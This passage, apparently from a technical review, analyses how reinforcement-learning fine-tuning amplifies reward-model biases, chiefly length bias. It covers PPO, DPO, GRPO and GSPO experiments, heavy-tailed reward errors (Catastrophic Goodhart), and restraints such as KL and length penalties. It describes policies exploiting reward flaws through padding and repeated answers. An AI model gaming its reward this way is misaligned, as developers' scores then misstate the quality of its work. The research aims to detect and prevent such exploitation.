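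These formulas give the size of a change but not which part of training caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

### Rare features

For features that are either present or absent, the covariance rule can be badly wrong. Say that 0.1% of the reference policy's answers contain some phrase, that the phrase adds 0.2 points to the reward, and that it is unrelated to length. It is worth more than a standard deviation of length, which adds 0.12 points. If $p$ is the phrase's original frequency and $w$ its reward, the exact formula gives

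$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{w/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{w/\beta}} = \frac{0.001 \times 54.6}{0.999 + 0.001 \times 54.6} \approx 5.2\%.$$

So the phrase still appears in only about 5% of answers, while the smaller reward for length has made the average answer 72% longer. Ranking the two by their effect on the score would wrongly suggest that the phrase is the bigger problem.

The covariance rule gives too low a figure. The covariance between the phrase and the reward is $w\,p(1-p)$, or about 0.0002, and dividing by β gives a rise of 0.4 percentage points, to 0.5%. The exact answer is ten times higher. The rule uses the feature's variance at the start, but the variance of a phrase, $p(1-p)$, rises as the phrase becomes more common. A normal distribution of lengths keeps its variance when it shifts, so this error did not appear in the length example.

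The gap widens quickly if β falls. With β at 0.025, the exact formula predicts the phrase in 75% of answers and the covariance rule predicts it in 0.9%, while the growth in length only doubles. A feature that looks harmless in one run can therefore appear in most answers in another run with the same reward model and a somewhat weaker penalty.

The optimum also doesn't show how long the policy takes to reach it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour's log-weight under GRPO rises in each batch by a learning constant times its prevalence times its average advantage. By that formula, a phrase in 0.1% of answers gains log-weight 500 times more slowly at first than one with the same advantage that appears in half of them. The rare phrase gains much more slowly than in the idealised update above, where an answer's gain does not depend on how common it is. Its gain is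 also uneven because of sampling. With batches of 64 prompts and eight answers each, the size that Wang and colleagues used, the phrase would appear about once every two steps. A short run could easily end before the phrase had spread at all.

### Features missing from the samples

If the reference policy never writes a certain kind of answer, multiplying its probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ still gives zero. Soubki and colleagues make the same point about a small simulated policy with 16 possible answers to each prompt. A trait that correlates with the reward can't rise or fall if none of the answers show it.

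A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so the practical question is whether training ever samples a given answer. An unsampled answer can still become more likely, because updating the network for one answer also changes its probabilities for others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes this effect in its update equation, where the change in an answer's probability is proportional to its current probability times a sum over the other answers, each weighted by a coupling term. Reinforcing 300-token answers may therefore make 500-token answers more likely before the policy has written one that long.

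*PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, splits its update into one part that reweights variants the policy already supports and another that moves the policy into new regions. A covariance computed from the reference policy's samples describes only the reweighting.

### Covariances that change as the policy moves

The spread of lengths and the slope of the reward may both change during training. In the example, suppose the standard deviation stays at 30% of the mean. By the time answers average 300 tokens, the standard deviation has risen from 60 to 90 tokens and the covariance from 7.2 to 16.2, so a forecast made at the start would be much too low. If the reward instead levels off at greater lengths, as in the curves Zhao and colleagues fitted, the covariance shrinks and the same forecast is too high.

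Wang and colleagues edited a reward model to value formatting less, then remeasured the covariance between formatting and the change in reward after 400 steps of training. It had doubled with β at 0.02 and changed sign with β at 0.005. They advise developers to recompute the covariance at a checkpoint. The exact formula for $\pi^*$ avoids this problem in principle because it uses the whole distribution of answers, not just a covariance, but developers can learn little from a few samples per prompt about the rare answers that a low β would make common.

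### When the KL penalty gives no protection

In all the examples so far, a KL penalty with a fixed β has kept both the reward and the movement finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail to do this if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$, so very large errors, though rare, can still be too common for the penalty to control.

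The proof constructs a policy that almost always behaves like the reference policy. Choose a high score $t$, and raise the probability of answers that score above it to $c/t$. Each of these answers earns more than $t$, so together they contribute at least $c$ to the average reward. The KL cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\, \log \frac{1}{P(r > t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ increases. For example, if the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ and $c$ is 10, then at $t = 1{,}000$ the policy gives such answers 1% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At $t = 100{,}000$, it gives them 0.01% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats, and they still contribute at least 10 points to the average score. With a normal curve, the logarithm grows like $t^2/2$, so the KL divergence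 increases as $t$ rises.

All of the extra reward can come from errors in the reward model, and then the answers are no better than the reference policy's. Raising β doesn't help, because there is almost no KL to penalise. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on the optimisation process, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the reward and the KL.

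They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions were close to normal, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would take more than 13 nats and add less than 0.03 points to the average reward, so they found no sign of the problem in these models. Both models are old and small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

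Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, lowering β can raise the true quality of answers without limit, but the proof assumes that the errors are independent of quality and that quality has no upper bound. They expect real reward models to violate the independence assumption. Length bias is a clear example, because longer answers often contain more useful content.

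For length, the penalty can fail even without a heavy tail. The running example assumed a normal distribution, in which very long answers are extremely rare. If the number of long answers instead falls off exponentially, in proportion to $e^{-L/60}$, the tilt multiplies this by $e^{0.04L}$, and the product increases with length. No optimal policy then exists, because making the answers longer always adds more reward than the KL penalty subtracts. Preventing this would require β above 0.12, more than twice its value in the example. Below that, answer length stays finite only if there is a generation limit or the reward stops rising with length.

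## Training runs: how much answers grew, and what caused it

Average answer length more than doubled in some training runs and fell by a third in others. The reward explains part of this range. The rest depends on the policy's starting point, the training prompts and how the algorithm weights long and short answers.

### Three PPO runs from 2023

Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train policies against the reward models they had audited. The policies started as supervised fine-tuned Llama models with 7 billion parameters, and β was 0.04. Average answer length rose from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

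Scores rose too. To measure how much of the gain came from anything other than length, the researchers sorted the answers from before and after training by length into bins 20 tokens wide. In each bin, they subtracted the old answers' average score from the new answers' average score. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A policy that had only shifted toward longer answers of the same kind would show no gain by this measure.

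On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 points, but when answers of equal length were compared, the gain was only 0.02 points, or 2% of the total. This share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The 2% figure is unreliable because few WebGPT answers were as short after training as before, so few length bins contained many of both. The researchers repeated the analysis on runs with β at 0.12, which kept the policies closer to their starting points. The equal-length share was 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

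That doesn't make the rest of the gain length bias, because the method also credits length with any better content in the longer answers.

### Growth beside the audits

The table sets the growth in these runs beside the audit results for the same three settings.

| Setting | Pairs where the preferred answer was longer | Correlation of score with length, within prompts | Growth in tokens | Growth in percent |
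|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 130 | 130% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 54 | 27% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 35 | 59% |

The less the preference data favored longer answers, the more tokens the answers gained in training. WebGPT had the least skewed data, and its answers grew the most. The reward models' correlations with length were a better predictor, since they matched the order of growth in percent, though not in tokens.

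Three settings give little evidence for or against a link between the reward model's length preference and how much answers grew. Three settings can be ranked in only six ways, so random guessing would get the order right one time in six, and more often if the researcher could decide after seeing the results whether to measure growth in tokens or percentages. The settings also differed in their questions and starting lengths, and the Stack policy's answers started close to its generation limit, so they had little room to grow.

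The WebGPT run shows that a slight skew in the data can precede a large change in the policy. The formula for the optimal policy explains how. A reward model that had learned only this skew would score the longer of two answers about 0.23 points higher. With β at 0.04, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.23/0.04}$, or about 300. A policy that once wrote the two answers equally often would then write the longer one more than 99% of the time. Real runs usually stop well short of the optimum, but the raters' mild preference doesn't limit how strong the policy's preference can become.

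The amplification can make answers shorter or longer. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of groups of reward models, summaries became too short when the reward was for factuality and too verbose when it was for quality. A short summary contains fewer claims that could be false, which may explain the difference. Combining several reward models reduced such problems but did not help when all of them made the same kind of error. Length bias could easily be a shared error if all the models learn from the same pairs.

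### Changing the reward and keeping the rest

Isolating the reward's effect requires runs that differ in little else. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Unlocking the Critic*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and competition mathematics. Their reward was the output of a frozen critic, the value function from an earlier PPO run, which had learned to predict whether a solution would be correct.

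This critic tended to score shorter solutions higher, and it is not a reward model trained on preferences. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, right or wrong, the correlation between score and length was −0.43. The researchers estimated how the score fell with length among solutions with the same outcome, then corrected for it to different degrees. One run used the uncorrected score, and another used the full correction. In two more runs, the correction grew with length only up to 2,828 or 3,558 tokens and stayed constant beyond that.

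They measured the strength of each correction as how much it varied among solutions to one problem, divided by the score gap between right and wrong solutions. All four runs started from the same policy and used the same problems in the same order, with a generation limit of 5,120 tokens and no KL penalty. The starting policy solved 21.2% of the problems in AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

| Strength of correction | Steps | Change in average length | Solutions at the limit by the end | Best AIME accuracy | Final AIME accuracy |
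|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 5% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 23% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 26% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 97% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

This is good evidence that the reward can control length. Each increase in the relative reward for long solutions moved the policy further toward writing them, as the covariance rule predicts. The size of the effect is less certain, because there was only one run at each strength and the runs had different numbers of steps. The largest increase in length would probably have been larger without the generation limit, which nearly every solution in that run had reached.

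The full correction did not keep length constant. A strength of about 20%, interpolated between the two middle runs, would have done so. A correction can be right on average and still leave a preference for length among some answers, which training can exploit. With a closely related version of the full correction, longer solutions still scored lower among correct solutions (a correlation of −0.26) but now scored higher among incorrect ones (+0.22).

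In three other runs, the researchers turned the corrected score into a pass or a fail. The correction was even stronger in these runs, at 91%, but average length stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps in each. Once a solution passed, a higher score did not increase its reward. Auditing the underlying score could not have revealed this difference, because it came from how training used the score.

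*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) compared a frozen reward with one updated during training. The reward came from a small classifier that estimated whether an answer was one of 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1 or was generated by the policy. The classifier used eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, with separate weights for answers to adults and to children. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations and then trained with GRPO and a KL penalty.

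The frozen classifier gave length a positive weight. During training, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. Ignoring interactions with other features, that increase raised the classifier's log-odds that an answer was a demonstration by about 2.4 for adults and 2.0 for children. By the end, the classifier ranked a demonstration above one of the policy's answers only 7.6% of the time.

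In the other run, the researchers kept refitting the classifier to the policy's recent answers. Length stayed near 648 tokens, and an AI judge preferred the policy's answers to the original Qwen model's in 85.8% of decided comparisons, compared with 58.1% in the run with the frozen reward. Both runs started from the same policy, and their classifiers were initially fitted the same way, so an audit before training would have shown much the same preference for length in each.

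The starting policy mattered too. When Wiliński and colleagues started from the original Qwen model, without fine-tuning it on the demonstrations, the frozen reward did not lengthen answers as much. This comparison is harder to interpret because they fitted the first classifier to the starting policy's answers, so the two frozen rewards may also have differed.

### Growth under DPO

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), policies trained with DPO also exploited length, on two standard sets of human preferences and across a range of training settings. The paper links this to out-of-distribution bootstrapping, in which, roughly, DPO fits an implicit reward to the answers in the data and the policy extrapolates from it to answers unlike any of them. Adding a length term to the loss prevented most of the growth in answer length and kept quality about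 the same, as judged by GPT-4.

Besides the preference data, DPO itself may also make answers longer. DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over all of an answer's tokens to measure how far training has raised the answer's probability. If an update raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a 100-token answer gains 1 and a 400-token answer gains 4. So the same change per token widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers more when the preferred answer is long.

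*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length and proposes a corrected loss. Policies trained with the corrected loss wrote answers 10–40% shorter and performed better, so some of the original length served no purpose. It is less clear whether that extra length came from the original loss, from a preference the policy had learned from the data, or from both.

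### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Reasoning models often train on problems with checkable answers, where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward has no length bias, yet answers have often grown during such training, most famously in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the growth to GRPO's loss, which averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over answers. In effect, this divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length.

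Suppose a policy gives four equally likely answers to a problem, two right and two wrong. Each pair has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 400. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

The two wrong answers earn the same reward, but GRPO divides each answer's penalty by its length, so each token of the short answer gets a penalty of 1/100 and each token of the long answer gets 1/400. Under the idealised update from the theory above, training multiplies the probabilities of the two answers by $e^{-s/100}$ and $e^{-s/400}$ before rescaling, where $s$ grows with the amount of training. At $s = 100$, these factors are 0.37 and 0.78, so the long answer makes up 68% of the wrong answers, and their average length has risen from 250 tokens to 304. Without the division by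 length, both probabilities would have fallen by the same factor and the average would still be 250.

Right answers, by contrast, get shorter on average, from 250 tokens to 196, because the short right answer gains more than the long one. Right answers also become more common, so the average over all four answers falls to 220.

So the division by length explains why wrong answers get longer but does not by itself explain a rise in the overall average. We can check this with the covariance rule. With $L$ for length and $A$ for the advantage, the first change in average length is

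$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(L, A/L) = \eta\big(\mathbb{E}[A] - \mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}[A/L]\big).$$

The average advantage is zero. If right and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths, the average of $A/L$ is also zero, and overall length does not change at first. If wrong answers tend to be longer, the formula predicts that overall length will fall. In either case, any overall growth must have another source. The formula treats each answer's probability as separate, but a single network writes all the answers. If a heavy penalty on short wrong answers trains the network not to stop early, it could also write longer answers to other problems.

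Experiments support the effect on wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues' alternative, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of by length and does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew in both runs as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the rise in reward had slowed. On test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and had similar accuracy overall. Because Dr. GRPO changes both divisions at once, this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

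In a different test, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared a policy trained on right and wrong answers with one trained on right answers alone. The first wrote longer answers. This fits the explanation in *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) that, with division by length, right answers push the policy toward shorter answers and wrong answers push it toward longer ones.

A rise in the average length of wrong answers is weaker evidence when there is no comparison run. *R$^2$PO* (2026) gives average lengths for answers to 100 school mathematics problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Right answers stayed at 212 tokens, while wrong ones rose from 281 to 295. The division by length could have caused this rise, but the policy could also have learned to solve the easier problems, so that its remaining wrong answers were to harder problems, which call for longer solutions.

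The same division affects some PPO runs. PPO's formula does not divide by answer length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu, Chen and colleagues examined did. One was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues had used, possibly in a different version. The division probably had only a small effect on their results. If a 200-token answer scores above average and a 100-token answer scores equally far below it, dividing by length increases the growth in answer length from the first training step by only an eighth, for the same average step size. A reward that favours long answers has a much larger effect.

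### Other ways of weighting long and short answers

Another common rule averages over all the tokens in a group of answers at once, so each answer counts in proportion to its length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO tended to be longer than right ones. With the average lengths from *R$^2$PO*, 295 tokens for wrong answers and 212 for right ones, this rule would give the average wrong answer 1.4 times as much weight as the average right one.

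*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a bias, whereas Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend weighting by tokens as the correct form of the objective. They use different standards. A longer answer contains more decisions, and summing their updates follows the gradient of the expected reward. In a finite sample, though, one side can dominate the update, which can make training unstable.

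Which rule gave higher accuracy depended on the model. On one set of training problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model finished with an average accuracy of 46.1% when each answer had equal weight and 43.5% when each token did. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the figures were 31.7% and 32.9%. Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in the models' answers. The larger model's answers varied more in length, and the smaller model had a wider gap between right and wrong answers.

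Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) treats each answer as a unit, including when it limits the size of an update. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for images and text separately with GRPO and GSPO, changing only the loss. Answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO, so an audit of the reward, which was the same in both runs, could not have predicted both results.

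GSPO also divides by answer length, so the division alone can't explain why answer length moved in opposite directions under the two algorithms. Liu, Yin and colleagues point to clipping, which discards updates that would change the policy too much. GSPO clips whole answers, and with their settings it discarded more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers therefore dominated the updates, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones.

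They then multiplied each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division. On test problems, the resulting policies wrote much longer answers than those trained with GSPO, averaging 3,940 tokens instead of 2,611 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 11,014 instead of 6,757 for a 30-billion-parameter one. The reward did not directly encourage this growth, since it penalised answers that came close to the generation limit.

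GSPO's correction for old samples also depends on length. A policy changes between writing an answer and learning from it, so the algorithm reweights the answer by how much more or less likely it has become. If the log-probability of every token has risen by 0.01, a 100-token answer is 2.7 times as likely as before, and a 400-token answer is 55 times as likely. GSPO averages over tokens and gives both a weight of 1.01, as *ReSPO* (2026) explains. The effect on answer length is hard to predict, because it depends on which answers have become more likely and how many of them the algorithm clips.

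### When longer reasoning helps

Longer answers can also be a sign that training is working. The policies that Liu, Yin and colleagues trained without the division by length gave longer and more accurate answers than those trained with GSPO. Average accuracy on mathematics tests was 41.3% versus 37.3% for the smaller model, and 80.0% versus 68.0% for the larger one.

Answer length also depended on the training questions. With GSPO, the image-and-text model's answers shrank when it trained on one set of questions but grew when the researchers added mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning. If the reward is for correct answers and a policy writes more because hard problems take more steps, the growth is not realised exploitation.

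It is still uncertain how much of the accuracy came from the extra length. Multiplying the loss by length changes which answers the policy learns most from, and that change could have raised accuracy even without longer answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that more frequent self-reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Dr. GRPO also matched GRPO's accuracy while producing shorter wrong answers.

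In the fully corrected run by Li and colleagues, the growth in length was useful at first but later became padding. In the first 110 steps, average length rose from 3,812 to 4,556 tokens, and AIME accuracy peaked at 29.2%, higher than in any other run in the paper. By step 250, solutions averaged 5,107 tokens. They stated their answer 68 times on average, up from about four at the peak, and 91% never finished their reasoning. Comparing only the start and end of the run would have missed the period when longer solutions coincided with better results.

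### Ruling out other causes

The most reliable way to show that a reward model's length bias caused longer answers is still to compare the run with a second one whose reward lacks that bias. Both runs need the same starting policy, prompts, loss, β, generation limit and number of steps, and ideally each would be repeated several times.

If that is impractical, the developer can check the loss by recording the weight each answer receives in an update, after any clipping or division by length. The covariance between this weight and length among answers to the same prompt shows whether the update favors longer or shorter answers. If it is positive while the covariance between reward and length is zero or negative, the loss is probably causing the push toward longer answers.

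A short run with scores shuffled among the answers to each prompt would test whether the algorithm itself lengthens answers. The shuffled scores contain no consistent preference for length, so steady growth would have to come from something else. Such growth is plausible, because in *Spurious Rewards* random rewards greatly improved the mathematics results of some Qwen models, though not those of Llama or OLMo models. The paper's explanation is that GRPO can amplify habits a model already has, such as writing solutions in the style of Python code. GRPO might amplify a habit of writing long answers in the same way.

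The developer should also compare lengths on a fixed set of prompts, since a change in the training problems can change answer length even if the policy stays the same. If answers can be graded as right or wrong, it also helps to compare lengths on just the problems that the policy failed both before and after training. Otherwise, the average length of wrong answers can change because the policy now solves the easier problems.

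None of these checks shows whether the added text is useful. To test this, someone could cut the new answers to their old length, keeping the most important content, and have readers compare the cut and full versions without being told which is which. If readers prefer the full versions, the reward model's higher scores for longer answers may have been justified.

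## Experiments with restraints: KL penalties, length penalties, generation limits and repaired reward models

A developer who doesn't want longer answers can change the training run or the reward model. Either can work, but a restraint that prevents most of the growth in length on one dataset may do nothing on another, and most restraints reduce the reward somewhat.

### Four changes to PPO

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to the PPO runs described above. They tripled β, from 0.04 to 0.12, and found that larger values kept the policy from learning. They scaled the reward by subtracting a running average of the scores and dividing by their running standard deviation. They omitted long answers, replacing any that exceeded a threshold with other answers from the same batch. Finally, they added a length penalty, which changed the reward to

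$$r' = r + \left(1 - \frac{L}{N}\right)\sigma_r.$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the running standard deviation of the scores. $N$ is roughly the starting policy's average length, set at 100 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 50 for RLCD. An answer therefore loses one standard deviation of reward for every $N$ tokens. The threshold for omission was 24 tokens above $N$.

Each cell in the table gives the average length in tokens, the average reward model score, and the win rate against the policy trained with ordinary PPO. Language models judged the comparisons, and a win rate below 50% means they preferred ordinary PPO.

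| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 100; −0.45; 42% | 203; 0.05; 42% | 59; 4.40; 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230; 0.25; 50% | 257; 0.74; 50% | 94; 5.50; 50% |
| β tripled | 120; −0.06; 45% | 250; 0.30; 45% | 97; 5.20; 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128; −0.05; 49% | 249; 0.40; 46% | 82; 5.00; 41% |
| Long answers omitted | 127; −0.13; 48% | did not converge | did not converge |
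| Length penalty | did not converge | did not converge | 72; 5.20; 44% |

(The gains in score differ somewhat from those in the analysis by length bins. For ordinary PPO on WebGPT, the gain is 0.70 points here and 0.82 there.)

No restraint returned length to its starting level, and every one lowered the score. Win rates fell only slightly on WebGPT, where reward scaling and omission gave answers little more than half as long as ordinary PPO's, with win rates that did not differ significantly from 50%. On RLCD, the answers from every restrained run that converged clearly lost. The annotators may favour long answers, in which case these figures overstate the loss in quality.

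### What a higher β does

If the policies had reached the optimum and the covariance rule held, tripling β would have cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT, the growth fell from 130 tokens to 20, more than the predicted drop to 43. On RLCD, it rose from 35 tokens to 38 instead of falling to 12.

The RLCD result is hard to explain. These runs lasted only 150 to 200 steps, and β has little effect on how a policy changes early in training. But the higher β did lower the score, from 5.50 to 5.20, so it was restraining something other than length. The three-token difference from ordinary PPO could easily be noise.

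Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with the reward model replaced by a formula that gives the highest reward at a target length. With a target of 156 tokens on WebGPT, answers averaged 118 tokens with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.04 and 167 with no KL penalty. With a target of 120 on RLCD, they averaged 98 tokens with the penalty and 163 without it. The KL penalty clearly held length down in these runs, and it also seems to have protected quality. On RLCD, the policy trained with the penalty beat the starting policy in 64% of comparisons, compared with 51% for the policy trained without it. The researchers hypothesize that the penalty discourages repetitive text, which the reference policy would rarely produce.

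A KL penalty can also act as a length penalty. The penalty is a sum over an answer's tokens, so a longer answer receives a larger penalty if the policy departs from the reference policy at a steady rate. At 0.02 nats per token and a β of 0.05, each extra token adds 0.001 points to the penalty. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) makes this argument about reasoning models and offsets the effect with a reward for length, which consistently led to longer answers. The penalty per token is zero at the start of training, when the two policies are identical, and appears only as they diverge.

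Reward scaling is closely related to changing β, since rescaling the scores is equivalent to rescaling β. On WebGPT, it gave nearly the same length and score as tripling β, but on RLCD it shortened answers while tripling β did not. The two methods may differ because the scale of the rewards affects how quickly PPO's value function learns to predict them.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) varied β between 0.0025 and 0.02 while training a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna policy. Higher values kept responses from growing too long, but the policy also stayed closer to its starting point and won fewer comparisons. When they clipped the reward, so that scores beyond a fixed limit earned nothing extra, β made little difference. Clipping helped at some settings, but a limit that was too tight kept the policy from learning.

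Many developers of reasoning models omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe for training on mathematics problems, drops it on the grounds that a policy learning to reason at length has to diverge far from the initial model. Training runs without the penalty need some other restraint on length.

### Length penalties

A length penalty cancels a reward model's preference for longer answers only if λ equals the slope of the score against length, which is $\rho\,\sigma_r/\sigma_L$, where ρ is the correlation between score and length. Singhal and colleagues set λ to $\sigma_r/N$, so the penalty is too strong if $\sigma_L$, the standard deviation of lengths, is greater than $\rho N$ and too weak if it is smaller. For WebGPT, ρ is 0.72 and $N$ is 100, so the threshold is 72 tokens, and $\sigma_L$ can cross it during training.

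The length penalty converged only on RLCD, where it gave the same average score as tripling the KL coefficient β (5.20) but with shorter answers, averaging 72 tokens instead of 97. On the other two datasets, WebGPT and Stack, the score did not rise during training, which Singhal and colleagues take as a sign of how much PPO relies on length. That interpretation fits WebGPT better than Stack, because answers of equal length had hardly improved on WebGPT, while about half the gain on Stack had come from something other than length.

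Chen and colleagues replaced this formula with a fixed, hand-tuned λ, because the covariance changes as the policy's answers change. With PPO, they tried values from 0.00005 to 0.001 points per token. The penalty improved win scores at a given length, but less than their repaired reward model did.

GRPO creates another problem for these penalties. Suppose a policy writes two wrong answers to a hard problem, of 100 and 400 tokens, and both get a reward of zero. Without a length penalty, both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. With λ at 0.0001, the rewards become −0.01 and −0.04. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1 for any positive λ. Even a tiny penalty therefore trains the policy to write shorter answers to problems it can't solve.

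Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, avoid this by multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it:

$$r' = r \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha L/\bar{L}},$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average length of the answers to that prompt. If all the rewards are zero, multiplying them changes nothing. With α at 0.33, the value they chose after a sweep, an answer twice as long as average needs a reward about 25% higher than an average-length answer's to break even. The method requires rewards that are never negative, since shrinking a negative reward would favour the longer answer. The rewards in their chat experiments met this condition because, to make training more stable, they had compared each score with that of a reference answer and converted the difference to a number between 0 and 1.

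They tested this on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a recent reward model from Skywork. With ordinary GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests, grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With the multiplicative penalty, they averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8 on the benchmark, compared with 90.6 for ordinary GRPO. The smaller model's answers grew from 1,139 tokens to 2,374 without the penalty and to 1,377 with it. Subtracting a length penalty instead made answers shrink quickly and damaged the task reward at every λ they tried.

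Length doubled under ordinary GRPO even though Skywork's reward models had given padded mathematics solutions lower scores in the audit by Fein and colleagues. A reward model can therefore penalise padding on one set of answers and still be used in a training run that doubles length. Some of the added text may have been useful, but the shorter answers scored at least as well.

### Limits that can pass for a weak bias

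Developers often set a generation limit just to save computation, but it can make a strong preference for length look weak.

In Singhal and colleagues' Stack experiment, the policy's answers averaged 203 tokens before training and 257 after it, but the evaluation cut off every answer at 256. (The extra token is probably a difference in counting.) Practically every answer must have reached the limit, so the measured growth of 54 tokens is a lower bound. The researchers report that the trained policy tended to keep writing without stopping.

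The limit also makes it impossible to say how well the restraints worked on Stack. Answers averaged 250 tokens with β tripled and 249 with reward scaling, which suggests that neither shortened them much, but the table would look much the same if, without the limit, ordinary PPO had averaged 500 tokens and PPO with the higher β had averaged 260.

On WebGPT, the generation limit was 156 tokens during training and 256 during evaluation. The trained policy's evaluation answers averaged 230 tokens, so it had not learned to finish within the training limit. Evaluating with the training limit would have shown at most 56 tokens of growth instead of 130.

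### How recipes score unfinished answers

A reward model learns to score complete answers, so its score for an unfinished one may be meaningless. Nathan Lambert warns in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that frequent truncation leads to unpredictable scores. The usual remedy is to score only finished answers with the reward model and give every unfinished answer a fixed low score.

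*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reconstruction of OpenAI's summarisation work, says the original code probably gave a score of −1 to summaries that did not end within 48 tokens. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) suggests a large negative score such as −10. How severe a fixed score is depends on the reward model. In Singhal and colleagues' runs, the starting policy's average score was −0.45 on WebGPT and 4.40 on RLCD, so a score of −1 would be about half a point below average on WebGPT and more than five points below on RLCD.

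When answers can be checked, the simplest rule gives zero reward to an answer cut off by the generation limit, the same as a wrong one. *SIRI* (2025) uses this rule and explains that it shortens answers when some correct answers to a problem fit within the limit and others don't, because only the short ones earn a reward and the policy learns to prefer them. ThinkPrune, a method described in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), lowers the limit in stages, from 4,096 tokens to 3,072 and then 2,048.

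Generation limits lower scores mainly on hard problems. In Li, Lou and colleagues' comparison, a policy trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens scored 32.5 on AIME 2024, and one with a limit of about 8,000 scored 34.8. Ordinary GRPO scored 41.0, with answers averaging 12,885 tokens. On the easier MATH500 problems, the two limited policies scored 86.5 and 87.6, compared with 87.2 for ordinary GRPO.

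Penalizing unfinished answers also adds noise to the reward, because sound reasoning can lose points just for being long. The DAPO researchers first addressed this by leaving unfinished answers out of the loss, which raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's AIME 2024 accuracy from 30% to 36%. Singhal and colleagues similarly omitted long answers, but this often failed. Their threshold was only slightly above the starting length, so it probably excluded many ordinary answers, which likely explains the failures.

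*DAPO* later adds a "soft overlong punishment", which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then rises steadily to one point at 20,480, the generation limit. Without the penalty, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 and still scores higher than any wrong answer. Adding this penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%.

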